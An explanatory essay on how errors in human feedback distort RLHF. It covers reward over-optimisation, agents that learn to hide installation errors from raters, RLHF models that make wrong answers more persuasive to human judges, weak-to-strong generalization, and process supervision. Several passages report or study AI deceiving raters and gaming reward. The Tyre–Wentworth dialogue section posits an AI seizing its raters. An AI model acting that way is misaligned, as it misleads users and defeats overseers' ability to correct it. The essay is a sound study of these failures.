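Reward models also carry errors from one question to another, because they score answers by features that many answers share. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, argues that unreliable raters lead reward models to give too much weight to length or agreement with the user and too little to factual correctness. It adjusts the Bradley–Terry formula to account for how well a rater's feedback is likely to match their true preferences, and the adjusted models gave more weight to factual correctness. But the method requires the developer to know beforehand where raters are unreliable.

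### When optimisation finds the error

A reward model can be right about most answers and still lead training to a false one. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. Suppose a reward model has learned from raters like these, and a user asks a question on which the evidence is mixed, so any true reply must be hedged. Of the language model's replies, 70% are true and hedged, which the reward model scores 1; 25% are false and hedged, which it scores 0; and 5% are false and confident, which it scores 2.

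This reward model doesn't look bad. Between two hedged replies it prefers the true one, and across all pairs of one true and one false reply, it ranks the true one first 83% of the time. Now let the developer draw several replies and keep the one with the highest score:

| Replies drawn | True, hedged | False, hedged | False, confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 2 | 84% | 6% | 10% |
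| 4 | 81% | 0.4% | 19% |
| 16 | 44% | under 0.1% | 56% |
| 64 | 4% | under 0.1% | 96% |

A little selection makes the replies more accurate because it removes the hedged falsehoods. With more selection, the developer almost always finds a confident falsehood. The average reward rises throughout, from 0.80 to 1.96, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the replies were still improving. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. RLHF applies a similar pressure because it also favours high-scoring replies.

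If the model could also have produced a true and confident reply, that reply would have scored 3, and heavy selection would have found it. The danger is greatest on questions where the model does not know the answer, or where nobody could honestly give a confident answer.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can also make systematic errors because they lack information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF for an agent that sees everything it does and a rater who sees only some of it. The rater forms a belief about what probably happened and prefers whichever behaviour has the higher expected value under that belief. This rater is sincere and coherent, but can still train the agent to do the wrong thing.

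Their example is an agent that installs software while the rater reads only the log. The numbers here are illustrative. An attempt succeeds half the time. A working installation is worth 6 points, no attempt is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −3, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −5 because the user doesn't find out about it.

In one version, the installer prints a message when it succeeds, and the agent can suppress error messages. The rater thinks an empty log probably means that the agent didn't try, with only a 10% chance that it hid a failure, and so values an empty log at −0.5. In the other version, the installer prints nothing when it succeeds, unless the agent asks for a long log, which the rater loses 1 point by reading. This rater thinks there is only a 10% chance that an empty log means success.

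| Version | Behaviour | True average value | Value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log reports success | Show errors | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Log reports success | Hide errors | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Log silent on success | Normal log | 1.5 | −1.2 |
| Log silent on success | Long log | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Log silent on success | Skip the installation | 0 | 0.6 |

In the first version, RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this failure deceptive inflation. The agent looks better than it would with the best behaviour because it makes the rater overestimate it more. In the second version, RLHF teaches the agent to produce long logs. They call this failure overjustification. The agent makes the rater underestimate it less than the best behaviour would, but it performs worse. Neither failure requires the agent to intend to deceive anyone.

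A more suspicious rater would fix the first version. If the rater thought an empty log had more than a 60% chance of hiding a failure, showing errors would look better to them. In the second version, suspicion causes the problem, but more trust would not fix it. If the rater thought an empty log had a 50% chance of meaning success, the agent would do best by skipping the installation. In the study's simulations, agents also switched to skipping it when the rater was trusting enough.

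To state their general result, let $J$ be the true average value of a behaviour and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its value as the rater sees it. Let $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$ be the average amounts by which the rater overestimates and underestimates what happened. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar E^+ - \bar E^-$$

If training moves the agent from the best behaviour to one that only looks best, $J_{\text{obs}}$ rises and $J$ falls, so the left side grows. Overestimation must therefore rise, or underestimation must fall, or both. Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures occurs in such cases, provided the same events always produce the same log.

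The researchers also gave the learning algorithm an exact description of the rater's beliefs. It then learned the best behaviour in three of their four small test cases, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. Ordinary RLHF had failed in all four. A real developer wouldn't have such a description, and even with one, some information would be missing. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so no number of comparisons can show how differently the rater values the two cases.

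Showing raters the eventual outcome would help in some cases. Knowing how the agent behaves would also help in theory, because a perfectly rational rater who knew this exactly could give correct feedback without seeing a log.

### What raters believe about the agent

Even a rater who sees everything that happened can be mistaken about what the agent will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, so a rater who assumes perfect driving will prefer it. Training on that preference may lead an imperfect car to take the cliff road and drive off the edge.

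They prove a limit on how much such a mistake can cost. If $\delta$ is the largest error in the rater's estimate of how good an action is for this agent, the trained agent's expected return satisfies

$$J \ge J^* - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $J^*$ is the best return that any set of labels for those comparisons could have produced, and $\gamma$ is how much a reward one step later counts compared with a reward now. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 1 point can cost up to 10. The proof assumes raters who always choose what they believe is better, single-step comparisons, and an agent that learns each situation separately.

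In a simulation on a 7-by-7 grid with cliffs, the researchers varied how often the agent acted at random and how often the simulated rater thought it did. A correct belief usually gave the best result, although an agent that acted at random 10% of the time did better with a rater who thought it never did. When the agent acted at random half the time, it scored −7.4 if the rater knew this and −8.5 if the rater thought it never acted at random. The biggest losses came from underrating a good agent. An agent that never acted at random scored 7.9 with a correct rater, but between 1.7 and 3.5 with raters who thought it sometimes did.

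To test whether people's beliefs about an agent affect their preferences, Dandekar and colleagues showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well, another group a video of it crashing, and a third group no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. People who had seen the crash preferred caution more than those who had seen good driving ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each of these two groups, the person who had seen the crash was more likely to have the stronger preference for caution, by 31 percentage points. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others.

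The analysis used only 138 of the 259 people recruited, and only the answers they were extremely confident about. The crash video might also have made people think about the dangers of driving in general rather than this car's abilities. To check this, the researchers asked people which skills the car should learn. Those who had seen the crash raised more safety concerns, but a general worry about safety could also explain those answers.

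If the effect is real, a rater can judge both clips accurately and still give harmful feedback. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters a representative sample of the current agent's behavior. This sample could also help Lang's rater, who has to guess what an empty log means.

### Does RLHF teach models to mislead people?

Lang and colleagues simulated both the agents and the raters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with RLHF, then asked people to judge answers from before and after training without saying which was which.

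The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on public votes between chatbot replies. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests that came with each problem. This imitated their participants, who usually checked programs with a few simple tests.

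The participants were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each question and could consult the passage, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes and could run the code. They earned more for correct judgements, so they had a reason to try. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their answers more often. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right, rose sharply:

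| Task | Rise in approval | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The rise was 24.1 points on reading questions with the first reward model, and 18.3 points on programming. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so people were not being lazier.

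Training seems to have removed the flaws that had helped people spot wrong answers. Before training, a model's argument for a wrong answer to a reading question might start by defending one choice and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs had more tangled code and often passed all the tests that participants wrote, whereas earlier they had usually failed the first one. Models trained on the correct answers instead of human feedback misled people far less often.

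Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of this came from faults in the training set-up. They accept that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but doubt that these experiments show how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF. They found from the code for the reading task that the reward models received only the question, the two choices and the model's argument, so they could not check an answer against the story. The language model was also given only the opening of each story during training, and by GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 89% of these extracts lacked enough information to answer the question. When a model cannot find the right answer and its reward doesn't depend on finding it, it can improve only by sounding more convincing.

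Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy slightly fell. They then gave both models the full stories, changed the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. With these changes, reward and accuracy rose together, and accuracy ended above 70%, compared with about 50% in the original experiment.

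They also cut the stories again while keeping the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the original fall in accuracy also depended on the older model, its prompts or both. The researchers didn't test the model and prompts separately, because each run needed eight expensive processors for about three days.

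Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general reward. They did not retrain the programming model. The programming set-up cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also did not repeat the human study. This leaves an important gap because false positives concern only wrong answers, so a model could be right 70% of the time and still make its remaining mistakes more convincing than before.

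Wen's team replied that they had made the reward models flawed on purpose. They noted that people with little time cannot check a long article either, and that earlier experiments on supervision had also withheld the text from judges. The team had not told the models to deceive anyone or rewarded them for doing so. They said that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs short, and that many companies cannot afford to avoid this. They still call the deception unintended, but accept that people can disagree about what counts as unintended.

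The reply is fair about the reward model, but less so about the language model. A reward model without the story is an extreme case of Lang's rater, and it learned from sincere judgements, though it had less information than the study's participants, who could see the passage. Hiding most of the story from the language model removes the information it needs to answer correctly, which doesn't simulate any weakness in human feedback. The human results are good evidence that training on a reward computed without access to the facts can make wrong answers more persuasive, but poor evidence of how often this happens when the model can find the answer and the reward can depend on whether it is correct.

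### Can a strong model outgrow its supervisor's errors?

A model that already knows a subject from its earlier training might treat a supervisor's mistakes as noise. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human rater. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They then measured the share of the gap between the two models that the larger one recovered:

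$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

On standard language tasks, a GPT-4 student trained by a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels, raised this to nearly 80%. When the students were reward models for a chatbot, they usually recovered only about 10%. These models are now several generations old, but the low figure was for the task closest to RLHF.

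The students did copy some mistakes. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the supervisor's errors. With unlimited data, plain training on the supervisor's labels should make the student imitate the supervisor perfectly. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues suggest that other models' mistakes may be hard for a model to reproduce, and that students do better when the supervisor's errors are harder to imitate.

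Later theory supports this and makes it more precise. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) discusses an inequality from earlier work:

$$\text{Error}_{\text{student}} \le \text{Error}_{\text{teacher}} - (\text{Misfit} - \epsilon)$$

The misfit is how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's labels, and $\epsilon$ is a remainder. If the remainder is small, the student's gain is at least as large as the misfit. This cannot hold for every kind of disagreement, since a student could disagree with its teacher and be wrong. Such results often assume that the student can represent the true answer.

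Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed simple image-recognition networks and found that, with plenty of data, the student corrects the teacher's labels early on, but further training can undo some of the benefit. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training too long, and concludes that the teacher must be fairly accurate and have well-calibrated confidence. But stopping early may not be necessary. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a student that is no more powerful than its teacher and is trained to completion, and suggests that the number of examples the teacher labels also matters.

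The most useful result for human feedback may be that the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one (*Accuracy Is Not Value*, 2026). A student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. Suppose one supervisor is wrong on 20% of questions, always because it trusts the longer answer, and another is wrong on 25%, in no pattern the student can learn. With enough labels, a student of the first will learn to trust longer answers and be wrong on the same 20%, while a student of the second may learn to answer nearly everything correctly.

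Human misconceptions often resemble those of the first supervisor. A language model can easily represent a preference for long, confident or agreeable answers, and it has read a great deal of text by people who share that preference. Burns and colleagues point out that their student models had no special training in imitating small models, whereas future models will be very good at predicting what people say and so may copy human errors much more easily.

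Some newer work tries to identify the bad labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers teachers and data with systematic biases, and retrains the student on the examples it is most confident about. *Trust Functions* (2026) aims to learn when to trust the weak teacher. It notes that students still tend to do worse than models trained on correct labels, and that confidently wrong labels can be especially harmful when the student is used on new kinds of data. Neither the teacher's confidence nor the student's is a reliable way to detect a shared misconception, because a student that has learned the misconception may be confident too.

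Tests based on human preferences can also reward the mistakes people make when they give feedback. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), models trained on labels from a small model, weighted by its confidence, beat models trained directly on human labels, by 56.6% to 53.9% on average across four subjects. But the scores came from another model trained to predict human preferences. If people overvalue confident answers, such a test would give a model a higher score for learning to sound confident.

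### A small loss or a disaster?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that training a powerful enough AI on human ratings would be fatal even if the ratings were only slightly wrong. Raters make regular, predictable errors, so the theory that best predicts their ratings includes those errors. An AI that perfectly maximised the ratings would look for the cases where people give high scores by mistake. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a 2023 online dialogue between Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, works through this argument.

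Tyre asks why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic, when it would seem to lose only some value in some places. Wentworth agrees that a reward model can be approximate, as long as it is approximately right everywhere. But he thinks human ratings differ wildly from what people want in some situations, and that a system that optimises hard will end up in those situations. The confident falsehoods in the table above are a small example. They made up 5% of the replies, and the reward model was right about most pairs, but heavy selection chose them 96% of the time.

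Tyre next suggests that a very large number of examples could specify a concept such as happiness without leaving out any important part. Wentworth replies that an AI might understand happiness and still not pursue it. Whenever happiness and high ratings differ in training, pursuing the ratings earns more reward. An AI that pursues ratings might, once it is powerful enough, take control of the raters or of the software that records their votes.

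Tyre objects that training would punish any attempt to seize control. Wentworth answers that an AI that understood its training well would know that the real raters could still mark it down for what it did in a simulation. Outside the simulation, it could seize the real raters, and the same reasoning would favour doing so. Tyre remains unsure, because simple aversions, such as one to harming people, might form before the AI understood the rating process well enough to exploit it, and might then persist. For this to keep people safe, the AI would have to generalise from particular harms to harm in general without going on to infer that only the ratings matter.

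In the comments, one reader disputes the claim that hard optimisation must destroy value. The argument assumes that each rating is the sum of true quality and an independent error. The answers with the very highest ratings will then mostly be very good if extreme errors are much rarer than extreme quality, but they may owe their scores mainly to error if extreme errors are more common. Another reader replies that the errors that matter aren't independent of quality, because the rating and the true value can become completely unrelated in unfamiliar situations. The first reader agrees that independence is a very strong assumption.

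Shared errors in ratings are therefore not enough for a disaster. The AI must also be able to reach situations where the ratings are badly wrong, optimise hard enough to find them, and pursue the ratings over what they were meant to measure. A model that writes confident nonsense meets the first two conditions in a limited way, but its answers usually don't cause disasters. The third condition is the most speculative. Larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, which is slight evidence against it, but they were imitating small models and were not rewarded for finding answers that the supervisor would overrate.

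## Does grading each step separate good reasoning from right answers?

Grading each step of an answer only partly separates good reasoning from right answers. It lets a developer see when a right answer came with a bad argument, which a single grade for the conclusion would hide. But raters can be wrong about steps too, and valid steps can start from a false premise. Voting theorists faced the same problem when they compared groups that vote on a decision with groups that vote on the reasons for it.

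### The discursive dilemma

Suppose a model concludes from a patient's medical records that the patient qualifies for a drug trial. The trial has two requirements, no heart disease and no conflicting medication, and the model argues that the patient meets both. Three raters read the records and vote.

| | No heart disease? | No conflicting medication? | Does the patient qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
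| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater is coherent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can guarantee a coherent group view if it allows every coherent combination of individual views, counts all voters equally, and settles every proposition in the same way, using only the votes on that proposition.

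A developer who saw only the bottom row might think the raters had contradicted themselves. To get a usable verdict, the developer has to choose between two procedures. The premise-based procedure takes the majority view on each premise and derives the conclusion from those views, so the patient qualifies. The conclusion-based procedure counts only the votes on the conclusion, and under it the patient does not qualify.

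### Right for the right reasons

Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, used Condorcet's jury theorem to work out which group decision procedure is better at finding the truth. The answer depends on whether the group only needs to reach the right conclusion or must also be right about the premises.

Suppose each of the three raters is right about each premise 70% of the time, and all their mistakes are independent. A majority of three is then right about one premise 78.4% of the time. If both premises are true, premise voting reaches the right conclusion only when the majority is right about both, which happens $0.784^2$, or 61%, of the time. A single rater accepts both premises, and therefore the conclusion, $0.7^2$, or 49%, of the time, and a majority of three such raters is right 49% of the time too. The other cases work out like this:

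| Premises that are true | Premise voting is right | Conclusion voting is right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 61% | 49% |
| One | 83% | 89% |
| Neither | 95% | 98% |

Conclusion voting does better when a premise is false because raters can reach the right answer by mistake. With one true premise and one false one, a rater correctly rejects the conclusion 79% of the time. That total is made up of 49% of cases where the rater judges both premises correctly, 21% where the rater wrongly rejects the true premise as well as the false one, and 9% where the rater misjudges both. So 38% of the correct votes rest on at least one misjudged premise.

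If each premise is true half the time, independently of the other, both procedures are right about 81% of the time. A developer who checked only the conclusions would see no reason to prefer either. But under premise voting, the group gets both premises right 61% of the time, whichever premises are true. Under conclusion voting, most of the raters judge both premises correctly only 49% of the time. Bovens and Rabinowicz prove that premise voting always does better when the premises must be judged correctly too. If only the conclusion has to be right, conclusion voting is sometimes more reliable, although Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004), in *Democracy and Argument*, found that premise voting still does better in most cases.

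When both premises are true, adding raters widens the gap in accuracy between voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion. With 101 raters, premise voting is right more than 99.9% of the time, but conclusion voting is right only 42% of the time. Conclusion voting gets worse as the group grows because each rater has a slightly less than even chance of accepting both premises. For more raters to improve it, each would have to be right about each premise at least 71% of the time.

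Wilcox's Monty Hall experiment is close to a real example, because most of the control group were right about the host's behaviour but wrong about the doors. A vote on the conclusion would have produced "one half", but a developer who applied Bayes' theorem to the majority view of the host's behaviour would have got two thirds. This works because the developer draws the inference instead of the raters. Raters who grade a written solution have to judge the inference too, and the same people would probably have rejected the step where door B becomes twice as likely as door A.

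### Process and outcome supervision in arithmetic

Outcome supervision grades the model's conclusion, while process supervision grades its premises and inferences. In mathematics, developers usually have an answer key, so the grade for the conclusion is correct. The remaining danger is that outcome supervision rewards the model for reaching a right answer through a bad argument.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured how often this happened. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model at DeepMind on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems whose answers are whole numbers. They counted wrong final answers, then asked people to check 200 solutions from each version of the model that had right final answers for mistaken steps.

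| Training and selection | Wrong final answers | Mistaken steps in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for final answers; most common answer of 96 | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitated human solutions; most common answer of 96 | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitated human solutions; chosen by a reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitated human solutions; chosen by a reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

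The first two models got about the same number of answers wrong, but the one rewarded only for answers made more mistakes in its reasoning. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and this model had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly multiplied 3 by 2 and then by 2 again, but wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". Uesato and colleagues chose this as an especially bad example, and it shows that some of the mistaken steps were garbled sentences rather than bad inferences.

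The raters often disagreed about which solutions had mistakes. For the first model, both raters found a mistake in 7.9% of the solutions, and at least one rater found a mistake in 31.7%. So they agreed on only a quarter of the solutions that either of them faulted, even though the problems were for schoolchildren and the raters had a reference solution. The 19.8% in the table is the average of the two raters' figures. For the second model, the same range is 4.8% to 18.0%. The two ranges overlap, so the difference between the models is less certain than it appears from the averages.

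The step labels added surprisingly little in the last two rows. The reward model in the third row was trained only to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Yet its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, and the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not carry over to other subjects, because in arithmetic a bad step rarely leads to a right answer. Where people rate the answers, by contrast, a persuasive falsehood can be a good way to get a high rating.

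In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with harder problems and about 800,000 labels, up from just under 10,000. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) reports their main result, that their system solved 78% of a sample of competition problems with process supervision, substantially more than with outcome supervision. Because this figure measures final answers, it shows that step labels help to find right answers, but is only indirect evidence that the reasoning was better. *FindTheFlaws* treats it as an open question whether the method would work in medicine, law or biology, where arguments don't divide so neatly into steps and mistakes are less clear-cut.

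Uesato and colleagues also give a reason to grade steps that has little to do with mathematics. An assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction could get more reward by steering them towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If raters instead score each action on its own merits, an action doesn't score higher because it later changed what the user wants. This removes one incentive to manipulate people, the kind Wentworth worried about in the dialogue on biased ratings. Raters can still misjudge the action itself.

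### Good chess moves with bad analysis

The models in those experiments are long obsolete, but newer ones still learn to give right answers with bad reasoning. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in chess, where a computer can check both a move and the analysis behind it.

They first trained models on 10,000 examples in a fixed format. For each of three candidate moves, the model had to state facts such as whether the move captures a piece, how play would probably continue, and how likely the player would then be to win. It then had to name the best move. Because each claim appeared in a predictable place, a simple program could extract it and compare it with the judgement of Stockfish, a strong chess engine. In the next stage of training, the reward was

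$$R = R_{\text{form}} + R_{\text{acc}} + \lambda \sum_k w_k r_k$$

where $R_{\text{form}}$ is for following the format, $R_{\text{acc}}$ for a good move, and $r_k$ for the accuracy of each type of claim. The weights $w_k$ shift during training towards the types of claim that the model gets wrong most. For comparison, Kim and colleagues trained other copies without the last term. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B:

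| Training | Finds the best move | Average error in win chances | Chooses the move its own analysis favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 21% | 31 points | 96% |
| Then rewarded for moves | 53% | 45 points | 72% |
| Then rewarded for moves and claims | 54% | 22 points | 98% |

The three columns measure, in order, whether the conclusion is correct, whether the premises are correct, and whether the model is coherent. Rewarding moves alone improved the first measure and worsened the other two. A second model, based on Llama, did even worse, contradicting its own analysis in 69% of positions after training on moves alone. Adding the reward for claims made both models better on the last two measures than they were before being rewarded for moves, with no loss of accuracy. An average error of 22 points is still large for an estimate of someone's chances of winning.

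Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on GSM8K with a much smaller model. Training on answers alone raised accuracy from 45% to 76%, but the share of answers that matched the model's own working fell from 82% to 62%. Their table shows the arithmetic within the steps improving slightly, from 64% to 66% correct, although their abstract says it got worse. Rewarding the steps as well again gave 76% accuracy, with about 90% of the arithmetic correct and 89% of answers matching the working.

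The contradictions suggest that the model often did not use its written analysis to choose its move. Uesato and colleagues had already cautioned that written steps need not reflect the network's internal reasoning. Grading an argument therefore assesses only the text. A model could pick an answer in some other way and then write a good argument for it, and a grader would be right to pass every step.

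### Grading the graders

Few subjects have anything like a chess engine. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. They collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs, and had experts give a sample of the proofs a score $s$: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The grader learned to list the faults it found in a proof and then give its own score $s'$. Its reward was $1 - |s' - s|$.

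This reward has the same problem it was meant to fix, because a grader could earn full marks by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing a flaw that wasn't there. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts score the grader's criticisms too, and used those scores to train a second grader, which checks whether the alleged flaws exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's mark. The average quality of the criticisms, as marked by the second grader, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But because the second grader's marks also helped set the reward, the first grader may partly have learned what the second one marks highly.

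Next they trained a model to write proofs and assess them. If $s$ is the grader's score for the proof, $s'$ the model's own score, and $m$ the mark for the quality of its self-assessment, the reward for a properly formatted answer is

$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

A model receives a reward of 0.24 for a fatally flawed proof if it explains the flaw accurately, and 0 if it rates the proof as perfect. It receives 1 for a sound proof that it rates as sound.

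As the proofs got harder, human grading became too slow. Shao and colleagues had the first grader assess each proof many times and the second grader check every alleged flaw. If the second grader upheld enough of the assessments that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If it confirmed no flaws, the proof got full marks. Unclear cases went to experts or were left out. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labels. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

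Human experts confirmed that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. Its solutions to the fully solved problems had passed all 64 of its own checks.

How much 64 passes help depends on the kind of mistake. If the grader has an independent 5% chance of noticing a flaw on each pass, the flaw has only a 4% chance of surviving all 64. But if the grader has learned to treat the flawed step as valid, the flaw can survive any number of passes. The experts who scored the first proofs may have introduced some mistakes of this kind, and later rounds without people had no obvious way to remove them.

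### Separate marks for support and truth

The proof grader gives one score for the whole argument. Other researchers have tried to score how well the reasoning supports an answer separately from whether the answer is true, as the two marks in the Monty Hall table did.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, used a language model to judge whether a response contained the information needed to justify its final answer and was logically consistent with it. They applied this check to correct answers from models learning from very few problems or unreliable rewards. In one experiment, they trained small Qwen and Llama models on eight mathematics problems. The Llama model got close to its highest reward after 55 steps, while two Qwen models took 170 and 302. But the Llama model's score on a separate test rose by only 11 points, compared with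 32 and 30 for the Qwen models. Many of the Llama model's correct answers came with reasoning that didn't support them, which suggests that it had memorised the answers.

The Qwen models also tolerated more errors in the answer key than Llama did. Rahman and colleagues replaced the correct answer with the model's most common wrong answer on a random share of the problems. On mathematics and science, Qwen still improved when up to 70% of the key was wrong, while Llama's results got worse once half of the key was wrong.

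Rahman and colleagues conclude that how well a model's reasoning supports its answers predicts whether the model will learn something general. Their evidence is clearest for mathematics. On science questions, all the models scored high for support, and on problems about graphs, Qwen and Llama scored about the same. To separate the models there, the researchers had to combine support with a measure of how varied the well-supported responses were.

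They also tried to show that models learn better when their steps support their answers. They first trained Llama on worked reasoning, which increased this support, and the model then learned much more from few examples and from unreliable rewards. Training on bare solutions to the same problems mostly failed. However, worked reasoning could also teach a model many other useful things.

Human raters can also give both marks. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) had raters assess answers to everyday questions from a Chinese search engine. One person marked whether each sentence agreed with the source documents, and a second marked whether it was true, using web searches and reference works. All four combinations occurred, including false sentences that agreed with the documents and true ones that didn't.

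The researchers then trained one reward model on both marks and a written explanation, and another on truth alone. The first model was slightly better at finding false sentences, with an F1 score of 0.34 compared with 0.32. F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that are false with the share of false sentences that are flagged, and a perfect model would score 1. Both models did poorly. False sentences were rare in the data, which makes them hard to find.

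The two marks weren't independent either, because the second person could see the first person's label. Agreement with a source is also a looser standard than support from it. In the paper's example, a document correctly states that George Orwell's novel *1984* was published in 1949, and a model answers that Orwell wrote it in 1949. Ma and colleagues blame the mistake on relying too much on a true source. A logician would say that the source doesn't support the answer, since authors can finish books before they publish them.

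Some methods don't score reasoning for truth. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, score a whole line of reasoning on the model's confidence, the reasoning's relevance to the question, the sources and the answer, and its coherence. One reason they give for scoring the whole is that a step-by-step grader can miss a mistake between steps when each step is fine by itself.

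Picking the highest-scoring reasoning from several attempts by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave the right answer 79% of the time, compared with 67% for a random pick. Scoring by coherence alone gave almost the same result, while scoring by confidence alone did slightly worse than a random pick. This may not show that coherence is a sign of truth, because the coherence score came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model that also rates the general quality of a text and may have been recognising right answers. For a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, the whole method raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

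### Mistaken steps and false premises

Even careful raters make some mistakes when grading steps, and longer arguments give them more chances to do so. If a rater wrongly fails 5% of good steps, a solution with 20 good steps will pass on all of them only 36% of the time. A majority vote of three independent raters on each step raises this to 86%. More votes don't help with a step that most people misjudge, such as the claim that two closed doors must be equally likely to hide a prize.

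People can't grade every step that a model writes in training, so developers train a process reward model to predict the grades people would give. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such models inherit the biases of imperfect labels, and that a language model trained directly against one can learn to exploit its regular mistakes. Reward models for whole answers have the same problem. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites 2024 research which found that existing step-grading models often did badly on problems harder than the ones they were trained on. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) therefore replaces the predicted grade with a programmed test of each step, which is possible only where a program can define what counts as a correct step.

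Step labels can also conflate truth and validity. Uesato and colleagues asked raters to mark the first step that stated something incorrect or made the right solution unreachable. The researchers then labelled all earlier steps correct, and that step and all later ones incorrect. In the random-host answer to the Monty Hall problem, the first step is the false claim that the host opened a door at random. The rest follows validly, but this system would label every step incorrect. If the raters had judged only whether each step follows from the ones before, the whole answer would have passed. Either rule gives a developer useful information, but a single mark per step can't show whether the premise or the inference was wrong.

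The raters in that experiment could also see a reference solution, so they knew the right answer while they graded the steps. That probably made their labels more accurate, but it meant the experiment didn't test whether they could judge a step fairly while believing a wrong conclusion, which the belief bias experiments suggest is hard.

### Proofs that a computer checks

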